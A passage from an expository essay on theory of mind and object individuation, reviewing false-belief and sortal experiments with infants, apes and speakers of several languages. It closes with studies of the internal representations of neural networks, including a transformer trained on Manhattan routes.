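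Apperly and Butterfill call this a *signature limit*. They compare it with infants' ability to track exact numbers of objects, which stops at three or four. Nothing about numbers explains why it should stop there, so the limit is a clue to the system infants use. Registration should have other limits too. For example, it can't capture the belief that there is *no* ball in the cupboard, because there is no object for the agent to be related to. But researchers have mostly run experiments on mistakes about identity.

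### Tests with children and adults

Before anyone had proposed registration, Ian Apperly and Elizabeth Robinson (1998) found that children have trouble with objects that fit two descriptions. In one case, a puppet had only seen an eraser that looked like a die, so he knew it as a die. Many children correctly said that the puppet did not know the die was an eraser, but gave wrong answers to questions that depended on this, such as where he would look for an eraser. In 2003, they found similar difficulties in five- and six-year-olds, who are well past the age at which most children pass the Maxi test.

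Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy (2018), in *Children exhibit different performance patterns in explicit and implicit theory of mind*, found no such delay. They gave 84 children aged three to six closely matched questions about false beliefs, some of which required understanding guises. The children did equally well on both kinds. This suggests that part of the earlier difficulty came from the earlier questions, which require a child to work out whether "an eraser" is the puppet's description or the speaker's.

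Low and Watts (2013), in *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot*, looked for the limit in eye movements. They tested 16 three-year-olds, 16 four-year-olds and 20 university students with films of a man behind a screen who could reach through either of two windows into a box. The participants first learned that he always reached for blue things and not red ones.

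The test used a toy robot dog that was red on one side and blue on the other. The dog travelled from the left-hand box to the right-hand one with its blue side towards the man and its red side towards the participants. Inside the right-hand box, where only the participants could see it, it spun round several times, showing both colours. It then returned to the left-hand box with its red side towards the man. It looked to the man as if a blue dog had gone into the right-hand box and a red one had come out. He wants a blue dog, so he should reach into the right-hand box, which is empty. An observer who tracks only what he registers will expect him to reach to the left, where he last encountered the only dog.

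In a separate location test, a puppet moved a ball from one box to the other while an actor was on the telephone. In both tests, Low and Watts recorded where participants looked during the 1.75 seconds after a signal that the actor was about to reach, then asked them which box the actor would look in.

| Group | Location: correct first look | Location: correct answer | Identity: correct first look | Identity: correct answer |
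|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-year-olds | 94% | 31% | 6% | 13% |
| 4-year-olds | 100% | 75% | 6% | 56% |
| Adults | 90% | 100% | 25% | 95% |

Nearly all the adults could say that the man would reach into the empty box, but most of them looked at the other box first. Low and Watts describe the identity scores for first looks as below chance but print p-values above 0.05 beside them. Those p-values look like a slip, or the result of a one-sided test for above-chance scores, because if 16 children were guessing, one or none would look correctly in only about one in 4,000 experiments.

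The figures fit the two-systems account, but the identity test is also harder for ordinary reasons. A viewer must work out which colour the man saw on each journey, always the opposite of the one she saw, and then conclude that he thinks there are two dogs. Low and Watts reply that a lack of mental self-control can't explain why adults fail, but 1.75 seconds is a short time for an adult too. Participants may also have looked left because they had just seen something blue go there and knew that the man liked blue. Low and Watts accept that this could explain the looks, though not the adults' correct answers. Filming from the man's side, so that viewers saw the colours he saw, would remove some of these difficulties while keeping his mistake about identity.

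Fizke, Butterfill and colleagues (2017), in *Are There Signature Limits in Early Theory of Mind?*, tested toddlers' actions rather than their gaze. Two- and three-year-olds could help someone who had a true or a false belief about a toy. Their help took account of a false belief about the toy's location, but not of a false belief that depended on the toy having two identities, such as a bunny that was also a carrot. This agrees with Low and Watts, although a toy that changes identity may again be more confusing than one that changes location.

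#### Evidence of earlier success

Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon (2009) had already reported that 18-month-olds can attribute a mistake about identity to someone else. They used two toy penguins, one of which came apart so that an actor could hide a key in it. When assembled, it looked just like the one-piece penguin. The infants had learned that the actor could expect one penguin of each type, with the two-piece one in pieces. In the test, the actor could see one assembled penguin, while the other was hidden under a cover. The visible one was the two-piece penguin, but the infants apparently expected her to mistake it for the one-piece penguin and reach for the cover when she wanted to hide her key.

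Butterfill and Apperly object that the actor need not be mistaken about *which* penguin she is looking at. She could think that the visible penguin is the one-piece type and that, since there is always one of the other type, that one must be under the cover. That is a mistake about a property, which an extended kind of registration could include. The objection is fair, but on this account the infants still attribute an inference to the actor, from what she takes one penguin to be to what she expects under the cover. Such an inference fits poorly with registrations, which are supposed to affect action independently of each other, or to interact only in ways that simple rules can capture.

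A similar reinterpretation has been proposed for a study in which a speaker with a false belief asks toddlers for her toy while pointing to a box that doesn't contain it. The blog post *Are human toddlers unable to understand the aspectuality of a puppet's belief* reports the view of Gergely Csibra, a coauthor of the study, that toddlers need only attribute a false belief about the toy's location. Later researchers could not reproduce the original result, and only adults passed their version. However, *Toddlers Succeed in Identity/Location Elicited-Response Task* reports that children of two and a half can answer a question about a false belief involving identity when the task makes few other demands. If that result holds up, it would count against an account in which the flexible system emerges only at about four.

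### Whether the looking results can be repeated

Low and Watts based their location test on a 2007 study by Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Csibra, which reported that two-year-olds look towards the place where someone with a false belief is about to search. Other laboratories later had difficulty replicating this result, sometimes even with adults.

In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), a team that included two of the original authors, showed the original films to 160 children aged 24 to 26 months. They found no evidence that the children anticipated the action. Only about half looked to the right place even when they did not need to consider the actor's beliefs, so the method could not test anything about false belief. By contrast, Low and Watts report that all their participants looked correctly by the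 second practice trial of the location test.

*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, run jointly by several laboratories, that tested knowledge and ignorance rather than false belief. Participants watched new films in which an agent either knew or did not know where something was. The looks of 703 adults differed between the two cases, but those of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not differ as predicted, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated actions directed at a goal. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or the films failed to reveal it.

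This study belongs to the ManyBabies programme, which repeats infant experiments in many laboratories. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) conclude from ten years of the programme that some infant findings replicate well and others do not, and that larger samples alone can't overcome the limitations of the methods. For now, toddlers' anticipatory looks are poor evidence that they attribute false beliefs, whether or not the task involves one object under two appearances. This weakens support for both the two-systems account and the view that infants understand belief, since each was meant to explain early success on false-belief tasks. The case for a fast system in adults is less affected, but evidence that people distinguish knowledge from ignorance does not show that they track a mistaken registration.

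### Apes

In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans while recording their eye movements. In one film, a man in an ape costume attacks an actor and hides in one of two haystacks. While the actor is away fetching a stick, the man moves to the other haystack and then leaves. When the actor came back, 30 apes looked at one haystack or the other, and 20 of them looked first at the one where the actor had last seen his attacker. Guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. In a second film, about a stone hidden in a box, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box where the actor had last seen the stone, a result less likely to come from guessing.

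The hidden thing was gone before the actor searched, so the apes weren't just looking at where it was. But both films concern only locations. An ape that represented the actor as registering the attacker in the left-hand haystack would look in the right place even if it had no grasp of how the actor thought of the attacker. To test guises, the film would need something like the two-coloured dog, so that the actor's search depended on his mistaking one thing for two.

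Katja Karg and colleagues came closer to this, also in 2016, with a game in which a chimpanzee competed for two sticks of food. The sticks were the same size, but one looked bigger to the competitor, who chose first and out of sight. A chimpanzee that understood this should have chosen the stick that looked smaller to the competitor, because it was more likely to be left. The chimpanzees did take the stick that looked bigger to the competitor less often in the game than when they chose without a competitor. But they preferred that stick when there was no competitor, so they may have expected the competitor to share their preference. In a version where they had no such preference, they chose at random in the game too. Six-year-old children had no preference for the stick either but still avoided it in the game, so they seem to have allowed for the competitor's view. This is some evidence that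 chimpanzees do not consider how a thing looks to others, although the game didn't involve a mistake about identity.

### Seeing and line of gaze

Even the claim that apes know *what* others see is disputed. A chimpanzee will avoid food that a dominant rival can see. It may represent the rival as seeing the food, or it may have learned only that rivals go for food when nothing blocks the line between their eyes and the food. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, because a chimpanzee that represents what the rival sees would have to use that same line to work it out. Researchers call this the *logical problem*.

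As Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, explains, Robert Lurz tried to solve it with an experiment about how a thing looks. Lurz's proposal has three stages:

1. A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee learn that yellow bananas are real and orange ones are fake. The subordinate sees the dominant take yellow bananas and leave orange ones.
2. The subordinate alone learns that a red transparent screen makes yellow things look orange and that a clear screen changes nothing. It learns this with toys, not bananas.
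3. In the test, a yellow banana is behind a red screen from the dominant's side, and an orange banana is behind a clear one.

If the subordinate thinks only about lines of gaze, it should leave the yellow banana alone, because the dominant has a clear line of sight to it. If the subordinate understands that the banana looks orange to the dominant, it should expect the dominant to ignore the banana, and so take it. This is a test of guises because the same banana would look different to the two animals.

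Buckner argues that the subordinate could succeed without any idea of how things look, by grouping situations according to what animals do in them. It might learn that a yellow thing behind a red screen calls for the same behaviour as an orange thing in the open. Since it has seen the dominant ignore orange bananas, it would then expect the dominant to ignore a yellow banana behind the red screen. Further controls could stop the subordinate from handling things behind the screens, but not from noticing that both situations seem to offer it the same opportunities for action. It would learn this from any experience that taught it how the screen changes appearances.

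Buckner concludes that the problem is about meaning, not experimental design. We recognise cows by their shape, mooing and smell, and a horse disguised well enough as a cow would fool us. Nobody infers from this that we lack a concept of cows and have only a concept of cowish looks and noises. The same difficulty arose over whether the frog's state is about the fly or the pattern of light on its retina. On Millikan's theory or Dretske's, a chimpanzee's sensitivity to line of gaze could count as representing seeing, because line of gaze matters to the chimpanzee only as a sign of what its rivals see. A sceptic needs a stricter theory of representation, and Buckner complains that the sceptics haven't said which one they hold.

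His own suggestion, which develops an idea Dretske published in 1986, is to ask whether an animal can learn *new* signs that another animal sees something and combine them with the old ones. If the signs have nothing in common except that they indicate seeing, then the fact that they indicate seeing explains why the animal uses them. Bennett's rule for alarm calls relies on much the same idea. The suggestion won't satisfy someone who insists that a long list of signs is still only a list, but experimenters can use it to decide what to look for.

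Butterfill and Apperly describe evidence of this kind from an experiment by Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton (2001) with scrub-jays, which hide food and steal each other's. Jays that had stolen before moved their food to new places if another bird had watched them hide it. Jays that had never stolen did little of this, although they had also been watched. A jay might use its own experience as a thief to predict what another bird will do, whereas a fixed rule about being watched doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

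Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tried something similar with apes in 2019. Some apes learned at close range that a barrier was opaque, while others learned that a barrier that looked the same from a distance was see-through. All of them then watched a film in which an actor stood behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque tended to look where the actor had last seen the object. They had never seen how anyone behaved behind the barrier, so they must have used their own experience of whether they could see through it. A determined sceptic can still say that they learned only which barriers block a line of gaze. Like the haystack film, the experiment concerns whether the actor saw the object move, not what he took the object to be.

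## Experiments on how infants, apes and speakers of different languages individuate things

Ralph counts one man as two, whereas Quine suggested that a baby who says "mama" may not be counting anything. In his view, she uses "mama" much as she uses "water", for something that comes and goes. When her mother walks back into the room, the baby greets more mama, as she might greet more water at bath time. Quine held that the child can think about objects only once she has learned the grammar of counting, which in English includes plural endings and words such as "a", "another" and "same".

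In *Individuals* (1959), P. F. Strawson drew a related distinction between referring to a particular thing and *feature-placing*, which is saying only that a feature is present, as in "It's snowing" or "There's water here." A toddler who says "duck" whenever she sees a duck may be doing the latter. To refer to a particular duck, she would have to distinguish between that duck coming back and another just like it appearing.

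Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, find two claims in Quine's view. The first is that children who haven't learned this grammar don't distinguish objects from substances at all, so to them a rock is no more like a stick than like a pile of mud. The second is that these children may notice that they can grasp a rock but not a puddle, yet have no idea of one rock as opposed to two.

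To find out whether a baby is only placing features, an experimenter could let her watch two identical toy ducks go into a box and then let her pull one out. If she remembers only that there is duck in the box, she has found it and may well stop. If she remembers two ducks, she should reach in again. She might also reach in again because she remembers a large amount of duck, but Lisa Feigenson and Susan Carey (2003) reported that infants of 12 to 14 months went by the number of hidden objects in a task like this, not by their total volume. The ducks need to be identical because a baby who sees a duck and a ball go in, and pulls out the duck, could reach in again just because she remembers ball, without counting anything.

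### A duck and a ball behind a screen

Most of the research has used toys that differ, because it began from a question about which kinds of thing infants can count. Philosophers call a concept a *sortal* if it settles what counts as one thing, and as the same thing later. We can't say how many things there are in a pack of cards until we know whether to count cards, suits or molecules. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants’ Metaphysics*, suggested that infants begin with a single sortal, *object*, which applies to any bounded body that moves along a continuous path, and acquire sortals such as *duck* and *ball* later. Until then, a baby would use position and movement, but not appearance, to work out how many things there are.

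In their first experiment, a toy came out from the far side of the left screen and went back, and then an identical toy did the same on the right. Nothing crossed the gap between the screens, so an adult would infer that there are two toys. When the experimenter turned the screens aside, the 12 ten-month-olds who had seen this looked for an average of 9.3 seconds when there was one toy and 7.5 seconds when there were two. They had shown no such preference in earlier trials that gave no clue to the number of toys. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, so these infants had probably expected two toys. But a baby who only placed features might also look longer at one toy, if she expected duck on the left and duck on the right.

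The second experiment tested three groups of 16 ten-month-olds with one wide screen and two different toys. The first group saw a duck, for example, come out on the left and go back, then a ball come out on the right and go back, and this was repeated several times. The second group saw the same thing after first seeing both toys together, one on each side of the screen. The third group saw no toys before the experimenter moved the screen.

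| What the infants saw first | Looking at one toy | Looking at two toys |
|---|---|---|
| No toys | 8.3 s | 11.7 s |
| Duck and ball in turn | 7.3 s | 10.3 s |
| Duck and ball together, then in turn | 6.7 s | 6.8 s |

Infants evidently prefer looking at two different toys to looking at one, so the experiment tested whether what they had seen beforehand reduced this preference. Seeing the duck and the ball one at a time hardly reduced it, and 15 of the 16 infants in that group looked longer at the pair. Seeing both toys together removed it. Xu and Carey had expected infants who saw the toys one at a time to lose the preference too.

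The infants had noticed the difference between the toys. In a third experiment, infants who saw the same duck repeatedly lost interest after the first good look, while infants who saw the duck and the ball alternate did not. The second group still looked longer at two toys, just as infants did with no clue. A simple feature-placing account also has trouble explaining this, because a baby who remembered "ball" behind the screen should have noticed its absence. Perhaps a baby with the concept of an object and nothing more specific can take the display for one thing that looks like a duck on one side and a ball on the other. Low and Watts's two-coloured robot dog is a real object of this kind.

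By 12 months, infants in the same laboratory did expect two toys. Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000), in *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, measured reaching instead of looking and found a change at about the same age. Infants saw toys come out of a box and go back in, then reached inside. The 12-month-olds who had seen two different toys and found one searched for the other, but 10-month-olds usually did so only if they had seen both at once.

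A failure in 16 infants may only mean that the experiment was too small. Wang and Kibbe (2024) make this criticism of research on how many objects infants can remember, in which psychologists have inferred firm limits from null results with fewer than 20 infants. The criticism applies only partly here, because Xu and Carey also found a clear difference between the two groups who saw the toys come out. We can be fairly confident that seeing both toys together helps ten-month-olds more than seeing how they differ, but less confident that the differences don't help them at all.

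### Easier versions of the test

Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, thought the task was too hard. Infants might know that there were two toys but still fail, because they have to remember what happened while the screen was up and compare it with a scene that has no screen. They tried a version in which the screen stays up. A ball goes behind the left edge and a box comes out at the right. In one condition the screen is wide enough to hide both objects, and in the other it is too narrow. An infant who takes the ball and the box for two things should find the narrow screen odd, because it can't hide both at once.

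Infants looked longer at the event with the narrow screen, but not when a ball went in and a ball came out. In *Object individuation in young infants* (1998), the same researchers reported this result in infants of four and a half months, less than half the age of those who had failed with the duck and the ball. When the researchers lowered the screen at the end, infants again had to compare two scenes, and they had the same difficulty as before. Wilcox and Schweinle (2002) say in *Object individuation and event mapping* that infants younger than about 11 and a half months generally fail such tests.

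In another test, Xu et al. (1999), in *Infants’ ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, showed infants a toy duck standing on a toy car. A hand then gripped the duck and lifted it. Either the duck came up alone or the car came up with it, as if the two were one object. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the car came too, but ten-month-olds did not. The toys were never hidden, so the younger infants didn't have to remember what was behind a screen, and their result is hard to explain by the difficulty of comparing scenes.

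Success with the narrow screen also has a more deflationary explanation. A baby can notice that a ball has become a box without concluding that there are two things, just as an adult who sees a conjuror's handkerchief change colour might still think there is one handkerchief. Lin et al. (2024) describe evidence that infants often notice changes without using them to count objects. Infants detect a violation when a large ball goes behind a narrow screen and a small one comes out, but even at 12 months they may not use the difference in size to work out how many objects there are. This doesn't fully explain why the width of the screen matters, but a baby might expect both ball and box to take up room behind the screen without thinking of either as a particular thing.

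Hildebrandt, Glauer and Kachel, in *Coming from a world without objects*, apply this kind of explanation to the whole field. They argue that infants in these studies may only be discriminating features, so their success doesn't show that they perceive objects as particulars. The proposal works best for tests with two different toys, and is harder to reconcile with infants who search according to the number of identical things and ignore their total size. One could reply that these infants register how many times duck went into the box, but an infant who counts duck and more duck separately has something close to the idea of another duck.

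The narrow-screen result needs more replication. FORRT's *Object Individuation in Infancy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a single attempt, by Krøjgaard and colleagues in 2013, and records its outcome as mixed. The researchers saw no sign that infants had used the differences between the objects, and their paper's title raises the possibility that movement attracted the infants' gaze. The evidence on looking times in general is more encouraging. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, combined 76 published and unpublished studies and concluded that infants respond both to displays that look new and to events that should be unexpected, and that neither effect reduces to the other.

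*Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, a study published in 2026, also looked at how infants count people. Infants saw two hands at a table, one in a white glove and one in a black glove, while a screen hid whoever the hands belonged to. The screen then slid away to show one person or two. If the hands pursue conflicting goals, an adult will guess that they belong to different people, since one person wouldn't thwart herself. The study concludes that infants too assume that any one agent acts and communicates coherently. If so, infants have a sortal besides *object*, because they count agents in a way that wouldn't work for ducks and balls.

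### Monkeys and apes

Infants begin to expect a duck and a ball at about the age when they learn their first nouns. Rakoczy (2015), in *Comparative metaphysics*, describes two findings that made psychologists suspect a connection. Infants who understand more words do better on these tests, and infants do better when an experimenter names the toys as they appear. One could take the suspected connection as a modern version of Quine's claim that only a creature with language can count things by kind.

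Nobody doubts that animals without language can track objects by position and movement. Rakoczy notes that many species search a box longer after two things have entered it than after one has. *Object individuation using property/kind information in rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta)* (Santos, Sulkowski and colleagues, 2002) adapted the infant experiments to test whether monkeys also use kinds. Monkeys that saw a person hide one kind of thing in a box, then found a different kind there, kept searching longer than monkeys that found what they had seen hidden.

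But things of different kinds nearly always look different too. Phillips and Santos (2007), in *Evidence for kind representations in the absence of language*, tried to separate kind from appearance and concluded that rhesus monkeys represent kinds. Later work supports this conclusion. Monkeys who had watched one fruit take on the appearance of another searched the box longer if the piece they found there didn't match the inside of the original fruit. They had apparently expected the piece to taste like the original fruit, despite the change in appearance.

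In *Ape metaphysics*, Mendes, Rakoczy and Call (2008) let great apes watch a piece of food go into a box they could reach into. On some trials, the experimenters secretly replaced it with a different food before the ape reached inside. Apes were more likely to search again when they found the wrong food. They also searched for a second piece when they had seen two go in and found only one. Capuchin monkeys behave similarly, and also look longer at the wrong food. But their looking and searching agree only for the group as a whole, so how long one monkey looks is a poor guide to whether it will search.

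These results make it very unlikely that an animal needs words to use kind or appearance in deciding whether to keep searching. Words may still affect infants, who may learn by two routes at once. The tests with swapped food also don't rule out feature-placing. An ape that remembers banana in the box and finds carrot has a good reason to reach in again, even if it has never thought of the banana as a particular thing. The same is true of Tinklepaugh's macaque, who kept searching after she found lettuce under the cup. The trials in which two pieces go in and the ape finds one are better evidence that it is counting.

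Experiments with human infants are similarly hard to interpret. According to Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013), 12-month-olds can use a difference in shape to tell objects of different kinds apart, but ignore a similar difference between two cups. This suggests that they individuate objects by kind, because a cup of another shape is still a cup. But objects of different kinds also tend to differ in more ways than two cups do, so the infants might only be responding to the number of differences.

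### New words for objects and stuff

Quine's claim was about children who already have words but lack the grammar of counting. Soja and colleagues tested such children by teaching them new words. In an object trial, for example, the experimenter showed a two-year-old a T-shaped copper plumbing fixture and said "This is my blicket." She then brought out a white plastic fixture of the same shape and a few bits of copper, and asked the child to point to the blicket. In one substance trial, she pointed to a heap of lumpy hand cream and said "This is my stad." The child could choose either hair gel in a heap of the same shape or the lumpy cream divided into several small heaps. In half of the substance trials, the original substance was in several heaps and the matching substance was in one.

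The children extended the two words differently. If Quine were right, they would have extended both by whatever resemblance they found most striking. In the second experiment, two-year-olds chose the match in shape and number on 89% of object trials and 32% of substance trials, where guessing would give 50%. For children of about two and a half, the figures were 91% and 16%. The children took "blicket" to apply to things of that shape and "stad" to apply to more of the same stuff, however many heaps it was in.

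In the first experiment, the objects had complicated shapes and the substances lay in plain heaps, so striking shapes could have explained the difference. In the second, the experimenters used simple objects, such as a wooden pyramid, and arranged most of the substances in elaborate patterns, but the two-year-olds responded just as the earlier group had. Grammar didn't seem to help the children. Some heard "This is a blicket" and "This is stad", which tells an English speaker whether the word is for a thing or for stuff, and they did no better than children who heard "my blicket" and "my stad". Two-year-olds who used "a" and plural endings well in their own speech were no better than the others at distinguishing the two sorts of trial (the correlation was 0.04).

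This is strong evidence against the first claim, that children see no difference between objects and stuff before they learn the grammar. The second is harder to refute, because a child could follow a rule that doesn't involve number, such as "if it's solid, go by shape; if it isn't, go by texture." Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones had argued that children extend words for solid things by shape. Soja and colleagues answer that the children also considered number. When Soja had earlier offered two-and-a-half-year-olds a *whole* object of the original material instead of pieces, they matched by shape only 73% of the time. Children seem to have known that bits of copper couldn't be a blicket because they weren't a single whole thing.

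Another possibility is that children prefer whole objects to pieces. In a third experiment, which involved no naming, two-year-olds asked to pick something to play with chose the whole object over the pieces on 65% of object trials. If we combine that preference with the 73% for shape by multiplying the odds, we would expect about 83%. The children of two and a half reached 91%, so something else may also have influenced them, but by much less than the raw difference suggests.

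In *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?* (1994), Carey completes her case against Quine with evidence from infants. If infants already track physical objects by position and movement, they have at least one sortal long before they can say "another". In Quine's defense, though, toddlers who have heard English for two years may understand some of its grammar of counting before they produce it.

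### English, Japanese and Yucatec Maya

Some languages lack the grammar Quine had in mind. Barner, Li and Snedeker (2010) give the example of Mandarin, where "three pencils" is *san zhi bi*, roughly "three units of pencil", much as English speakers say "three pieces of chocolate". Linguists call the middle word a *classifier*. Japanese works similarly. If people learned to distinguish objects from stuff only through plurals and "another", Japanese children should learn to do so late or never.

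Imai and Gentner (1997), in *A cross-linguistic study of early word meaning*, gave English and Japanese speakers, from two-year-olds to adults, a task like the one with the blicket and the stad. Both groups, even the two-year-olds, extended words for things with complicated shapes to other things of the same shape. With simply shaped solid lumps, English speakers treated the lump as an object and matched its shape, while Japanese speakers were divided or preferred its material. With substances, Japanese speakers matched material more consistently than English speakers did. So the basic distinction between objects and stuff doesn't depend on English grammar, but speakers of different languages may draw it in different places.

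It isn't clear that English and Japanese speakers see the lump differently. Li, Dunham and Carey found the same effect of language in five experiments, some with Mandarin speakers, but not in a sixth, which didn't require anyone to interpret a noun. An English speaker who hears a new noun may guess that it names a kind of object because so many English nouns do, and a Japanese speaker has less reason to guess that. Imai and Mazuka (2007) give language a larger role. They hold that everyone distinguishes objects from substances, but that language affects how people construe particular things, sometimes only for a moment.

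John Lucy compared speakers of Yucatec Maya in Mexico with Americans on tasks that involved no new words. In one, people saw a small cardboard box and said whether a plastic box or a piece of cardboard was more like it. Americans usually chose the plastic box, and Yucatec speakers the cardboard. In another, people compared pictures that differed in the number of animals, tools or portions of some substance. Both groups noticed changes in the number of animals and paid little attention to the number of portions, but only the Americans treated the number of tools as important. This matches the grammar, since English has plurals for both animals and tools, whereas Yucatec speakers mark the plural mainly for living things. Lucy and Gaskins (2003) found that seven-year-olds in both groups mostly matched by shape, and that the groups diverged at about nine, years after the children had learned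 to talk.

Villagers in Yucatán and Americans differ in more than grammar, however, since children in industrial societies grow up among manufactured things that people mostly tell apart by shape. Speaking a language with classifiers also does not always make people favour material. Sera, Johnson and Kuo found that Mandarin speakers relied on shape more than English speakers when they categorised solid objects, perhaps because several common Mandarin classifiers depend on shape. How often children who speak both Maya and Spanish choose by material depends on the language of the task. Presumably such children don't acquire a new ontology whenever they change language, and a Yucatec speaker who matches the box with the cardboard can still count boxes. These choices therefore probably show which resemblance people are attending to rather than what they take to exist.

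In *Ontological Relativity* (1968), Quine used a Japanese phrase for "five oxen" to illustrate how little speech can settle about what a noun refers to. We can take the noun to apply to each ox and the classifier to be part of the numeral, or we can take the noun to mean "cattle", a kind of stuff, and the classifier to mean something like "head of". Both translations fit everything that Japanese speakers say about oxen. People who extend a new noun by material seem to treat it as a word for stuff, so the experiments add some evidence, but they can't show how to divide a phrase's meaning among its words when both translations of the phrase are correct.

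### Objects and series of stages

Suppose one baby represents a duck as a thing that lasts. Another represents only *stages*, each a duck for a moment, and groups stages into one series when a continuous path connects them. Both watch the two screens with the gap between them. Because nothing appears in the gap, the first baby expects two ducks and the second expects two series. When the screens turn aside and there is only one duck, the first baby finds a duck missing and the second finds the latest stage of a series missing, so both should look at the scene for the same length of time.

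More elaborate tests don't reveal which ontology a child has. If the first baby learns that the left-hand duck squeaks, she will expect it to squeak later, and the second baby will expect later stages in the left-hand series to squeak. A toddler who has learned "blicket" for the copper fixture would choose the white plastic one whether she took the word to apply to fixtures or to stages of fixtures.

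Looking and searching behavior can still rule out some ontologies. Someone for whom all duck is a single scattered thing has no reason to search a box for a second duck. A baby who counted every stage separately would have counted many before the first duck went back behind its screen, and one who counted undetached parts would find several in a single duck, so neither would expect just two. The experiments can't rule out a baby who groups stages into series, because we defined the series so that each duck has exactly one, as Quine did with his proxy functions. Evans's reply about "gavagai" doesn't help here, because it depended on how speakers combine words, and a ten-month-old doesn't yet combine any.

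## Neural networks with similar outputs and different internal states

A psychologist can't look inside a baby's head to see whether it represents ducks or series of duck-stages, but a researcher can at least look inside an artificial *neural network*. A neural network is a program made of simple units, usually arranged in layers, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection multiplies the number passing along it by a *weight*, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. The numbers in the units at a given moment are the network's internal states. A researcher can record all of them, change any of them and rerun the network on the same input. She can also build two networks that behave alike and compare their internal states.

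### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and returns the colour at that point. Running a network on every point produces the whole picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour at that resolution. The researchers could also draw a picture for each unit inside a network, showing how active that unit is at every point.

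The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. Small random changes to the networks that generated the images eventually produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues made the second network by keeping the layout of the first, replacing its weights with random ones, and training it with the standard method to produce the same colours, so the two skulls look identical.

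The networks' internal states are very different. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right sides match from the early layers onwards, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the final layer, and many units show irregular patches that look nothing like a skull. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network may open the mouth or make an eye wink, while changing any one weight in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that make no sense as changes to a face.

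Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network has a part for the mouth that is spread across many units, which examining one unit or weight at a time would miss. They looked at combinations of units, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network's skull still lost its structure, while the Picbreeder skull still changed in orderly ways. These results make a distributed mouth part less likely, though the researchers could try only some of the possible combinations.

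The comparison doesn't show why the networks differ. Visitors to Picbreeder may have favoured networks whose offspring varied in sensible ways, and nothing in the second network's training rewarded that. It is also unclear how far the result applies to large networks. Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models are disorganised in the same way. They point out that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but made mistakes with chickens, ducks and geese. They also note that such signs fade in larger models, either because the disorganisation has gone or because it no longer affects the answers.

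The two networks divide up the work in quite different ways, as the first has a part that controls the mouth and little else. It is riskier to conclude that the first network's ontology includes mouths and the second's does not, because both networks only turn positions into colours, and only the people who used the website saw a skull. The different division of work should still matter if somebody trains both networks to draw the skull with its mouth open.

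### A street map behind bad directions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as N, NW and E, and the models learned to predict the next turn. The best model, which was trained on random walks, chose a legal turn 99% of the time.

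The researchers then reconstructed a street map from the model's routes. They kept the intersections in their true places and added a non-existent street only when they couldn't fit a route to the real ones. The map still contained physically impossible streets. The model also did much worse when they forced it off course on three quarters of its turns. They concluded that the model was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

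Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the same model. They computed a characteristic pattern for each intersection by averaging the model's internal states when the taxi was there and subtracting the average for all intersections. On new routes, they located the taxi by finding the pattern closest to the model's internal state. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was right at least 90% of the time.

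The researchers also tested whether the model uses these patterns. They removed the pattern for the taxi's current intersection and added the pattern for another intersection one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the correct turn from the new intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they used patterns for random intersections. The model also stores streets. When the researchers gave it an intersection's pattern and a turn, the correct next intersection's pattern grew the most for 77% of the streets they tested.

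The bad routes came mostly from the model losing track of the taxi's location. Its 4,516 patterns share a small space and overlap, so a weak signal for one intersection can be confused with the signal for another. The signal weakens when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the taxi's. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every turn, the proportion of routes without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On the forced detours, success rose only from 63% to 72%, so either other things also go wrong or the correction is imperfect.

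This shows the risk in judging a system's ontology from its mistakes, because a tourist with an accurate map who misreads a street sign will also give impossible directions. The case is also a fairly clear example of a state that can be wrong. On Dretske's or Shea's theory, training has plausibly given each pattern the function of indicating that the taxi is at a certain intersection, so the state is false when the taxi is somewhere else.

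The original verdict seems better supported for the models trained on efficient routes instead of random walks. In those models, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% to 17% of intersections to the same standard, although the models tracked the direction of the destination. They may reach it without representing the streets, much as a person can by walking towards a tower visible over the rooftops.

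### Forces or ellipses

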